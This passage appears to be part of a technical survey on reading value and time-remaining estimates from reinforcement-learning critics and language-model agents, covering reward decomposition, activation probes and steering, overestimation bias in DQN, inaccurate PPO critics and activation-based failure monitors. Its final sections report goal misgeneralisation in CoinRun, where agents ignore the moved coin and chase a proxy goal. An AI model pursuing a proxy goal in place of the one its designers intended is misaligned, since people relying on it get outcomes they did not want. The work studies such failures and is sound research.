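Predicting the number of steps remaining works best when there is one event to count down to. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead predicts reward with a method called temporal reward decomposition, which gives the network one output for the expected reward at each of the next N steps and a last output for all reward after that. The outputs add up to the ordinary value.

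In their example, a drone can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 each or up a path to a treasure chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26, which suggests that the paths are similar. The separate outputs are

down: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]
up: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]

The total reward is the same, but the coins come earlier.

The network learns these outputs much as an ordinary critic learns its value. The target for the first output is the reward just received. The target for each later output is the preceding output's prediction at the next step, multiplied by the discount factor. After the drone's first move down, for example, the correct outputs are [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. Multiplying the first four by 0.95 gives the last four numbers of the earlier prediction. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum didn't produce the right decomposition, which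 makes sense because many sets of outputs have the same sum.

In a game with a single reward R at the goal, dividing the output for step h by R·γ^h gives the probability of reaching the goal at exactly that step. These probabilities distinguish a longer route from a lower chance of success, which a single value can't do. In a survival game with a reward of 1 per step, dividing by γ^h gives the probability that the episode is still running at step h.

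The method can only separate the first N steps. In the earlier example of an agent that arrives after either 10 or 1,000 steps with equal probability, with γ = 0.999 and N = 40, the outputs would show a 50% chance of arriving at step 10, and the last output would be 0.184R. That value fits a 50% chance of arriving at step 1,000, but also a 19% chance of arriving just after step 40. Towers and colleagues suggest grouping steps to look further ahead, so that 10 outputs of five steps each would cover a 50-step Ninja level, but the prediction would then be accurate to within five steps at best.

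The method was tested on Q-learning agents for Atari games, with N = 40 in the examples. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward about every eight or nine steps. It predicted the timing of the first two rewards precisely, but its prediction for the fourth was spread over about ten steps. In Seaquest, a submarine game, firing immediately instead of waiting moved a predicted reward earlier but did not change the later predictions. In Breakout, the prediction for the next reward depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for a reward 40 steps away depended more on the bricks.

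Towers and colleagues ran these tests on agents they had retrained, using existing agents as teachers, for 1 million steps on recorded data and 4 million steps of play. With N = 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (against 387 for their teachers), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Agents with similar scores can act for different reasons, so an explanation of the new agent may not apply to the old one. For a PPO agent, a researcher could avoid this by leaving the policy unchanged and training the state-value version of the method on recorded episodes.

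*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits predictions by reward type as well as by time, and can also predict events. For the Crafter agent, such a predictor could separate expected achievements from expected loss of health, and one trained to predict death could estimate when the episode would end.

### What the policy itself represents

A network trained to count steps can be accurate even if the policy has no representation of the remaining time, and the reverse is also possible. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network internally represents the best moves of future turns, and that its output depends heavily on them in some positions. The moves-left head outputs only a number of plies, which doesn't show which moves the network has represented.

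The estimate can also describe an agent other than the one acting. The value network that Amin and colleagues trained predicts how many steps a mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the robot would need. They retrain it after each round of data collection, but the newest policy may be faster than the agents that produced the data, which would make the predicted time too long.

Researchers can get information from the policy itself by reading its activations. Liang and colleagues describe monitors such as SAFE, which predicts failure from the features of the acting robot model and can raise an alarm before anything visibly goes wrong. Such a monitor needs refitting for every new policy, whereas one that uses only video works with any robot. As with any probe, a monitor's success doesn't show that the policy uses the information it detects.

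An estimator and a policy can also rely on different features. The CoinRun agents may run to the end of the level wherever the coin is, while a countdown network trained on the same levels could have learned to measure the distance to the coin. Its countdown would be accurate on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end, but with the coin in the middle, it could reach zero while the agent kept running.

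## Probing language-model agents for the value of their actions

Language-model agents choose actions by generating text and usually have no critic, so an observer who wants a value estimate has to build one, typically by training a probe on the model's activations. The probe may compute a value that the agent itself does not compute.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to find out why agents make poor choices even after seeing enough to make better ones. They used three publicly available models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters.

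### Agents that go in circles

Their first task, Grid, uses a 5 by 5 board with hidden obstacles. The agent sees only the four cells next to it, but every prompt includes a map of the cells revealed so far. The agent knows where the goal is and has 24 steps to reach it. Across 1,400 maps, Qwen-7B reached the goal 12.6% of the time, GPT-OSS 54.6% and Qwen-32B 58.1%.

Luo and colleagues counted a run as looping if its actions contained the pattern A, B, A, B, such as up, down, up, down. By this measure, Qwen-7B looped in 81.2% of its runs, Qwen-32B in 41.6% and GPT-OSS in 32.5%. These rates may be too high because the pattern, taken literally, also covers up, right, up, right, which can be an efficient diagonal route.

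In the second task, WebShop, the agent receives a shopping instruction, then searches a simulated online shop and clicks on products for up to 15 steps. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on how well the product it buys matches the instruction. Qwen-7B averaged 0.509 over 1,502 tasks, compared with 0.293 for Qwen-32B and 0.250 for GPT-OSS. Qwen-32B often browsed for a long time and bought something in only 51.5% of its runs, compared with 76.0% for Qwen-7B. Doubling the limit to 30 steps hardly helped. GPT-OSS's reward rose to 0.284, but the share of its runs that contained a loop rose from 36.3% to 53.3%.

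An agent may loop because it represents the board incorrectly, or because it represents the board correctly but misjudges its moves. To test the first explanation, Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to label each of the 25 cells as free, blocked or unknown. The probe labelled all 25 cells correctly in 72% to 80% of states, depending on the model, so an incorrect representation of the board probably explains only some of the loops.

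The Grid prompt may also make loops hard to leave. In the examples that Luo and colleagues print, it lists the agent's position, the goal and the map, but not the agent's earlier moves. An agent that returns to a cell without discovering anything new would then receive the same prompt as before. If it always takes its most probable action, it will make the same move again and can stay in the loop until it runs out of steps.

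### Two ways to define an action's value

In Grid, the value of a move is the negative of the number of steps still needed after it:

V(s, a) = −d(s′, g)

Here s′ is the cell the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route on the agent's current map, with unknown cells treated as free. In one example, the goal is three cells above the agent, and the cell directly above the agent is blocked. Moving left or right leaves four steps to the goal, and moving down leaves six. The probe takes the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of the prompt and outputs one number for each of the four moves. Luo and colleagues trained it on 1,200 maps and kept 200 others for validation and testing.

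This probe estimates the number of steps remaining along the best route on the map, not the route the agent actually takes. If an agent moves back and forth between two cells, a correct probe would alternate between, say, four and five steps until the episode ends. An observer could recognise the loop from this pattern but couldn't predict when the episode would end.

WebShop has no map from which to calculate an action's value, so Luo and colleagues estimated it by letting the model continue 40 times from each product click it might make and averaging the final rewards. This estimates Q^π(s, a), the value of the action under the agent's own policy. With 40 runs the estimate is rough. If each run earned 0 or 1 with equal probability, the difference between two products would have a standard error of about 0.11, and products whose true values differ by 0.05 would be ranked in the wrong order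 about a third of the time. The probe is therefore a linear classifier that takes the difference between the activations for two products and predicts which one has the higher estimate, rather than predicting the value itself.

Luo and colleagues compared each probe with a rule of thumb. In Grid, the rule favours the move that leaves the agent the smallest Manhattan distance from the goal (the number of rows plus columns still to cross). In the example above, this rule would send the agent into the obstacle, and it rates left, right and down as equally good. In WebShop, the rule ranks products by how closely their words match the instruction, using TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight.

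### When the probe is right and the policy is wrong

The probes for all three models ranked actions well from the middle layers onwards. The table shows how often the probe and the policy chose the better action in the same state.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
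| Grid, Qwen-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation: the activations contain the right ranking, but the agent often doesn't follow it.

The contrast between the two middle columns only reflects the gap in accuracy between the probe and the policy. For Qwen-7B in Grid, the probe chose the best move in 97.9% of states and the policy in 41.4%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the probe would be right and the policy wrong in about 57% of states, close to the 58.3% observed. The probe was also trained on the right answers, while the policy had only a prompt.

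In WebShop, the policy chose the better of two products 49% to 55% of the time, which is about chance. The selection of states probably explains part of this. Luo and colleagues sampled 48 actions in each state and kept only states in which the model clicked on at least two different products. This excluded states where the model always chose the same product, perhaps because it was clearly the best, so the figures cover only choices the model was unsure about.

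It is harder to establish that the agents compute these values themselves, though in Grid there is a good argument that the model does much of the computation. How much an obstacle lengthens the route depends on where the agent and the goal are, and a linear probe can't combine these facts on its own. Yet the probe ranked moves correctly even where a detour made the Manhattan distance misleading. Another probe, trained to predict the distance to the goal from every cell on the board, was much more accurate than the Manhattan distance for cells behind obstacles.

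However, Deverett and colleagues' agent with random recurrent layers suggests that some of this mixing can occur without training. One could test this by fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the model, or to numerical encodings of the map, position and goal.

In WebShop, the probe may be detecting how well a product matches the instruction rather than a prediction of future reward. Products that match usually earn more, so the probe could rank them by match even if the model had predicted nothing about what follows the click. Word matching alone was already a strong baseline, and the probe was right in only about 80% of pairs.

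### Pushing activations towards the better action

To test whether the policy uses the value that the probe detects, Luo and colleagues first moved the activations along the probe's direction, much as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. These edits had little effect on the agent's preferences at any layer.

They then learned how activations change when values differ, a method they call Natural Value Transport. In Grid, they ran pairs of prompts that were identical except that a newly revealed cell was marked as blocked in one and free in the other. For each pair, they recorded the change in activations, Δh, and the change in the four distances that the probe decoded, Δv. In WebShop, each pair consisted of two products on the same page. They then fitted a matrix B that minimises

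Σ wᵢ·‖Δhᵢ − B·Δvᵢ‖² + λ·‖B‖²

where wᵢ weights the pairs and λ keeps B from growing too large. To raise the agent's preference for an action, they added α·B·δv to the activations, where δv is the desired change in value and α is the strength of the edit.

An edit along the probe's direction can have a different effect from the learned edit. Suppose that when an action's value is 1 higher, one activation rises by 1 and another by 2. The second also varies for unrelated reasons, so the probe puts all its weight on the first. An edit along the probe's direction then changes only the first activation, while the learned edit changes both. If the later layers use only the second activation to choose the action, only the learned edit affects the choice.

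The learned edits shifted preferences towards the better action fairly consistently in the later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits from a scrambled version of B did this. When Luo and colleagues made the probe-direction edit as large as the learned one, it worked at some layers, but without a consistent pattern across tasks.

Finally, during play, they used the probe to choose which action to favour and the learned edit to push the model towards it.

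| Task and model | Runs | Success rate or reward | Runs with a loop | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen-7B | 100 | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS | 100 | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen-32B | 100 | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-7B | 671 | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS | 503 | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% | 16.5% |
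| WebShop, Qwen-32B | 454 | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 55.1% |

Every result improved with steering, and Qwen-32B had the largest gain in WebShop. But steering had almost no effect on loops in WebShop. The test covered only runs in which the agent had to choose between several products, and 2.0% of Qwen-32B's runs in that group looped, compared with 29.4% over all tasks. Most of its loops apparently happened in runs outside the test, so it remains unknown whether an unused value estimate explains them.

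In Grid, steering reduced looping, especially for Qwen-7B. However, steered runs were compared only with unsteered runs, and a random disturbance might also break some loops, since one different move can give the agent a new prompt. The Grid controller also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the probe's highest-rated valid move. If the unsteered runs lacked this correction, it accounts for part of the gain.

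Even with steering, Qwen-7B reached the goal on only 30 of 100 maps. An agent that always followed the probe would have chosen the best move in about 98% of states and would probably have solved most maps. Luo and colleagues didn't let the probe choose the moves because they wanted to study the model's own decisions. Steering evidently transfers only part of the probe's information into those decisions.

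The edits may also change more than value. Marking a cell as blocked changes the model's information about the board as well as the distances, and the matrix B captures whatever changes along with the value. A policy that turns away from a move after such an edit could be responding to the information that something is in the way. The experiments show that the model can rank moves better than it acts, and that some edits bring its rankings and actions closer together. This isn't enough to establish that the model contains a value estimate that it takes into account but then acts against.

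### A gap between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem through the agent's choices. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on a fixed 9 by 9 board, where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt shows the whole board at every step, and the model writes out its reasoning before it moves. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

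Their measure combines two estimates. Probes for the agent's position, the key and the door give a probability for every possible state, which they treat as the agent's belief. The value function g comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed actions to the preferences that would explain them. It assumes that the agent chooses a move with a probability proportional to exp(g), where g is the value of the state the move leads to, and it fits g to the moves the agent made. The belief-action gap is then

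R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, and E averages over the states that the agent may believe it is in. In the worked example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, a difference of 1.48. If the agent knew exactly where it was, it could expect 5.34, so uncertainty about its position accounts for a further 1.39.

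The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, so the model's actions became more consistent with its estimated preferences. But the agent's position became harder to decode. On states the probes hadn't trained on, they found its exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't improve decisions simply by making the model's picture of the board more precise.

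The size of the drop is uncertain because it depends on a weak value model. On new states, that model correctly predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the value functions for the two stages separately, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both.

A control experiment on a board with four rooms is directly relevant to Luo and colleagues' results. A value function trained to predict the agent's own moves was right 45.4% of the time, while one trained on shortest-path moves, using the same activations, was right 96.0% of the time. The activations therefore contain far better information about the task than the agent's moves reflect. A decoded value also depends heavily on the labels researchers choose, since the more accurate value function describes the planner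 that supplied its labels.

The most direct examples of the gap are three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues separately asked the model whether that direction was blocked, it answered correctly each time. These are only three cases, and a direct question may bring out information the model didn't use when it chose the move.

They also tracked how the choice formed by interrupting the reasoning at many points and forcing an answer. The probability of the agent's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with a change in whether the model correctly answered questions about the current state.

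Changing the text affected these choices much more than editing activations did. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the prompt. Adding one sentence that named another move as correct always switched the choice when the model's probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and switched it in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more.

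By contrast, when Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the last 12 reasoning tokens, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random direction. Replacing all the activations of those tokens at one layer with activations from another decision succeeded in 20.8% of cases. A probe on the same activations could predict how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. As in Luo and colleagues' experiments, a quantity that was easy to decode was a poor means of controlling the agent's choice, though Okcu and colleagues tested only certain layers and kinds of edit.

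### How much text is left

Each response a language model writes is like a short episode that ends when the model produces an end marker. A task can take many responses, so you can't tell how many actions remain from the number of tokens left in one response. But that number can be counted exactly, so predicting it is a good test of whether activations contain information about remaining length.

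Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens were left in a response. They excluded responses that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, always guessing the median was off by 70 tokens on average. Predicting the response's length once, at the end of the question, and then counting down was off by 44, and making a new prediction at every token was off by 37.

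Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the model's answers to the same question vary in length. When Llama answered each maths question ten times, the lengths differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens on average. The probe's error in predicting total length was 42 tokens at the end of the question. A simpler model that used only the question's length and words achieved about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median, so part of what the probe detects is the question's length and topic.

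Merzouk and colleagues also tested each probe on tasks it hadn't trained on. For Llama, the table shows the probe's error divided by the error from always guessing the test dataset's median. Values below 1 mean the probe was better than the guess.

| Probe trained on | School maths | Multiple-choice questions | Long reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
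| Long reasoning problems | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Counting up to a number | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

Across all three models, probes trained on natural-language tasks beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on counting tasks beat it in only 2 of 28, both times on another counting task. Transfer is partial and can fail badly. For example, the long-reasoning probe does worse on school maths than guessing the median.

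Probes also transfer poorly to longer texts. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided chains of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 21.2% of the time on chains of more than 16,000 tokens, which were longer than any in its training data. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller model for maths, accuracy fell from 30.7% to 13.1%.

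Like the step count in a game, the number of tokens so far can be enough to predict progress, and it is easy to decode. *LARFT* (2026) reports that activations at the end of a response encode its total length as early as the second layer. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found that estimates based only on a token's position and the average length were often about as good as their probes. They also measured how much the length varied when a model continued several times from the same point. For Qwen3-4B, the variation was about 3% of the full scale, while the best version they trained to report its own progress was off by 16%, so better estimates seem possible.

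The probe's estimate can also rise in the middle of a response, which a plain countdown can't do. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to reconsider, Merzouk and colleagues' estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. In one example, it jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. The rise might mean that the model represents that more work remains, or the probe might have learned to add tokens whenever the word appears, because "Wait" tends to come before long passages in the training data.

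Unlike the value probes, the length probe gave a direction that changed behaviour. Steering Llama's activations along it at layer 24 shortened the average answer from 227 tokens to 155 with one sign and lengthened it to 283 with the other. Merzouk and colleagues chose the layer after trying three, and the other two gave erratic results. They didn't test random directions, and they caution that steering doesn't show that the model uses this estimate without intervention.

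*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports similar results, mostly for Qwen models. A linear probe predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the question's activations alone, and changing the magnitude of certain directions in the activations changed that number. The paper describes this as planning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) is more sceptical. Its probes' top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only up to two steps ahead. It also notes that length can be predictable for trivial reasons. For example, when the task is to decide whether a count is odd or even, the length of the reasoning is usually proportional to the length of the input.

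The question doesn't fully determine how long the reasoning will be. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced only the first token in the opening of an existing chain of reasoning. A first token that usually begins longer chains made the reasoning after the opening longer, and one that usually begins shorter chains made it shorter. A probe that uses only the question would give the same estimate in both cases.

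## How accurate value estimates are and when they mislead

A value estimate is harder to check than a length probe's prediction for a language model. Counting the tokens in a finished response shows how far off the probe was, but a value estimate predicts an average, and one run shows only a single outcome. If a critic estimates that an agent has an 80% chance of winning and the agent loses, the estimate may still have been right.

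### Measuring the true value

The most direct method is to restart the environment from one state many times, let the agent play on with its own policy, and average the returns. If a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average of N runs has a standard error of

√(p·(1 − p)/N)

where p is the true probability of success. With 256 runs, the standard error is at most 0.031.

The method needs many runs when outcomes vary a lot. For a 10-point Ninja level that the agent fails one time in four, a researcher would need about 1,900 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.1 points, the difference that ten extra steps make at γ = 0.999.

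Many environments can't restart from the middle of an episode, so researchers often run whole episodes instead and compare the estimate at each step with the discounted return that followed. Averaging the differences over many steps removes most of the chance variation and leaves the bias, the amount by which the estimates are too high or too low on average.

However, errors in opposite directions also cancel in that average. For example, a pole-balancing critic that doesn't receive elapsed time as an input and outputs 90.1 at every step has an average error of zero over a 1,000-step episode, even though its estimate is about 10 too low at the start and 89 too high at the last step. A critic can therefore pass this check and still be useless as an indicator of remaining time.

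### Atari agents that expect too much

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested the value estimates of DQN (deep Q-network), a Q-learning agent that learns Atari games from the screen. They ran the trained agents for several episodes and compared the average discounted return with the network's average estimate. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, slightly in some and extremely in others.

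The bias comes from Q-learning's training target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), which uses the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 0.6 three times in four and 0.4 once in four, so it averages 0.55. More actions make the problem worse. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest of m estimates is too high by an average of

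ε·(m − 1)/(m + 1)

Q-learning's targets use the maximum of the estimated action values, which on average overestimates the true maximum when the estimates contain random errors. If all actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the average overestimate is 0.33ε with two actions and 0.89ε with 18, the size of the full Atari action set. This excess enters the targets for earlier states and can grow to about 100 times its size at γ = 0.99. A PPO critic's target contains no maximum, so this bias doesn't apply to it.

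Overestimation doesn't always harm play. For example, DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its value. But in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose, so anyone judging it by those estimates would have concluded that it was improving.

The comparison isn't exact, because van Hasselt and colleagues took the true value from the best policy found during training, but the estimates from the network as training went on. Where the policy had got worse, the final estimates were probably even further above the final policy's true value. In these agents, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the true value can't exceed 100, and an observer can reject any higher estimate without running a game.

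Double DQN reduces overestimation by using one network to choose the best next action and an older copy of that network to estimate the action's value. If an error in the first network makes an action look best, it inflates the training target less, unless the copy has the same error. In the plotted games, Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true values than DQN's. The average score in Asterix rose from 6,012 to 15,150. Across all 49 games, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

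*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured Double DQN's bias in 57 Atari games and found that its estimates were still too high in all but Montezuma's Revenge. The 2015 Double DQN agents had scored zero in that game, and an agent that never finds a reward has little to overestimate. The paper attributes the remaining bias to the older copy of the network, which is too similar to the current network to provide an independent estimate.

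One method trains two Q-functions, with separate outputs on shared hidden layers. When one is updated, it chooses the next action and the other provides that action's value. This method reduced overestimation in 42 of 57 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47. It also raised the average score relative to human play, excluding the extremes, by 31%.

Reducing the bias further didn't keep improving play. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. In 11 of the games, Nagarajan and colleagues also trained each network on its own data. The estimates fell further and performance dropped substantially. An observer can't correct the bias with a fixed adjustment, because its size and direction depend on the game, the network and the training data.

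### Critics that fit their own predictions

A PPO critic can match its training target closely and still misestimate the true value, because the target contains the critic's own earlier output. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured this on simulated robots, using data the critic hadn't trained on. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the critic's estimates were close to its training target but about 50% away from the true value.

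A critic's estimates can be close to its training targets but far from the true values. Suppose a robot never falls and receives a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99 its true value is 100, but the critic's estimate is 50 in every state. The one-step target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, so the critic appears to be off by 1%. With generalized advantage estimation and λ = 0.95, the target is 58.4 and the apparent error is 14%. The real error is 50% in both cases. Continued training would slowly raise the estimate, but the policy also keeps changing, and the true value changes with it.

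A 50% error in the value estimate would make it nearly useless for working out how many steps remain. In the same survival task, the true value is 63.4 when the robot has 100 steps left. An estimate that is 50% too low implies 38 steps, and one that is 50% too high implies 300.

The 50% figure may overstate the critic's mistakes because it is an error relative to returns, which vary by chance in ways no critic could predict. Relative errors also become very large when the true value is close to zero, as it is just before a fall.

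An inaccurate critic can still be useful in training. Ilyas and colleagues measured the noise in policy updates when the baseline was the critic, when it was a much more accurate value function fitted to 5 million steps of data, and when there was no baseline. The critic reduced the noise far less than the accurate function did, and at the usual sample size its improvement over no baseline looked small. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with the critic. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its critic is accurate.

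Later work found similar problems. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) reports that value networks settle on poor solutions and fit the actual return badly. Its method searches a population of slightly altered copies of the critic for a better one, which led to policies with higher returns. The inaccurate Q-values that Letcher and colleagues (2026) found for the Reacher arm come from a different algorithm, but they suggest that large errors weren't limited to the agents of 2018.

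### Estimating the chance of solving a maths problem

Language models are well suited to the more exact check because they can continue from any point in a response when given the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) used this to test the critics that PPO trains alongside a language model. Its most detailed results are for DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition maths problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the true value is the probability that the model will solve the problem. At each reasoning step, the researchers had the model write 256 continuations and took the share of correct answers as the true value.

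The VinePPO paper counts a value estimate as correct if it is within 0.05 of the model's success rate from that step. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. It often gave high values to steps from which the model almost never succeeded, and low values to steps from which it almost always did. VinePPO replaces the critic with the average result of nine new continuations from each step, and its estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time.

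These percentages depend on how many steps are easy to judge. If the true probability is 0.5, the closest averages that nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. VinePPO's high accuracy therefore suggests that the model's success or failure was already almost certain at most steps. The critic was wrong about a third of the time even though most of the true values were probably near 0 or 1.

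The critic did worse at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training its accuracy was close to chance (20%), and it improved only slightly. The task is difficult because most steps hardly change the probability of success, and 256 continuations can't reliably separate steps whose true values differ by a few percentage points. But VinePPO's averages consistently identified the best step with high accuracy, so the critic missed detectable differences.

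The critic's error also grew as the reasoning progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps are more varied. The averages, by contrast, became more accurate towards the end because the model's continuations varied less. The critic is therefore least accurate when used to predict whether a nearly finished solution will succeed.

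This did not show up in explained variance, a standard measure of how much of the variation in returns the critic's estimates account for, which was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic could reach that range just by recognising which problems are hard. If the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a critic that gave every step of a problem the same value, 0.95 or 0.05, would have an explained variance of 0.81 but couldn't rank any two steps of the same problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would fit both of their results.

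The critic's errors slowed PPO's training. VinePPO, which differed only in how it estimated values, matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of PPO's training time on the 7-billion-parameter model and a third on a smaller one, although each of its iterations took longer. Other methods, such as GRPO, also drop the critic and instead compare each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The PPO and VinePPO measurements come from fairly small models solving maths problems, and a larger model's critic could be more accurate.

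### Running past the coin

A critic can be accurate on the levels an agent trained on and still mislead an observer on other levels. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and is always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on ordinary levels and then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

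The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that earned it rewards. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together, so pursuing either one earned the same reward.

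Varying the coin's position is an effective remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at collecting it. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also learned to collect coins placed elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the end of the level rather than the reward itself.

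If the agent has passed the coin and never turns back, its true value is 0, but the critic's estimate keeps rising towards 10 as the agent approaches the wall. The number of steps implied by the estimate then reflects the distance to the wall, where there is no reward. Hilton and colleagues' search for unusual advantages would probably miss this error, because the TD error is only −0.01 per step when the agent stands at the wall with an estimate of 10.

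### What attribution showed about the coin

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier LessWrong post, applied Hilton and colleagues' attribution tools to levels where the coin had been moved. On ordinary levels, the tools had attributed increases in the value estimate to the coin, but on the changed levels they generally showed no positive attribution to it. One feature had clearly corresponded to coins on ordinary levels, but on the changed levels coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers describe these results as somewhat inconclusive.

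They got a clearer result by plotting the value estimate over one episode. It rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than at any point near the coin, although they thought the coin plausibly had some effect too. They also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues published, and it ran past the coin in the same way.

In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton pointed out a weakness in the attribution test. jbkjr and Langosco had used the unfamiliar levels both to select the directions that contribute most to the value estimate and to measure their contributions. If the coin contributed less on those levels, its direction might not have been selected, and the display would omit it even if it still raised the estimate. Hilton suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and measuring their contributions on the unfamiliar ones.

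Even if the coin's contribution did fall, the early layers might be responding less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers might be giving the same response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both. He also noted that the agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the changed levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares in the top left corner. The images therefore differed from those in training by more than the coin's position.

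The published paper's comparison of 950 images doesn't depend on selected directions, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. Langosco and colleagues also computed the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The coin showed up in the gradients even though its presence made no measurable difference to the average estimate. A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes in a pixel, which can differ from the effect of removing a whole object.

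### Did the actor and critic learn different goals?

Langosco and colleagues then let the agent walk through the end wall. They reasoned that if the policy had the same goal as the critic, the agent should stop at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. In the episode they plot, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin would normally be, but the agent moved past that position. They conclude that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

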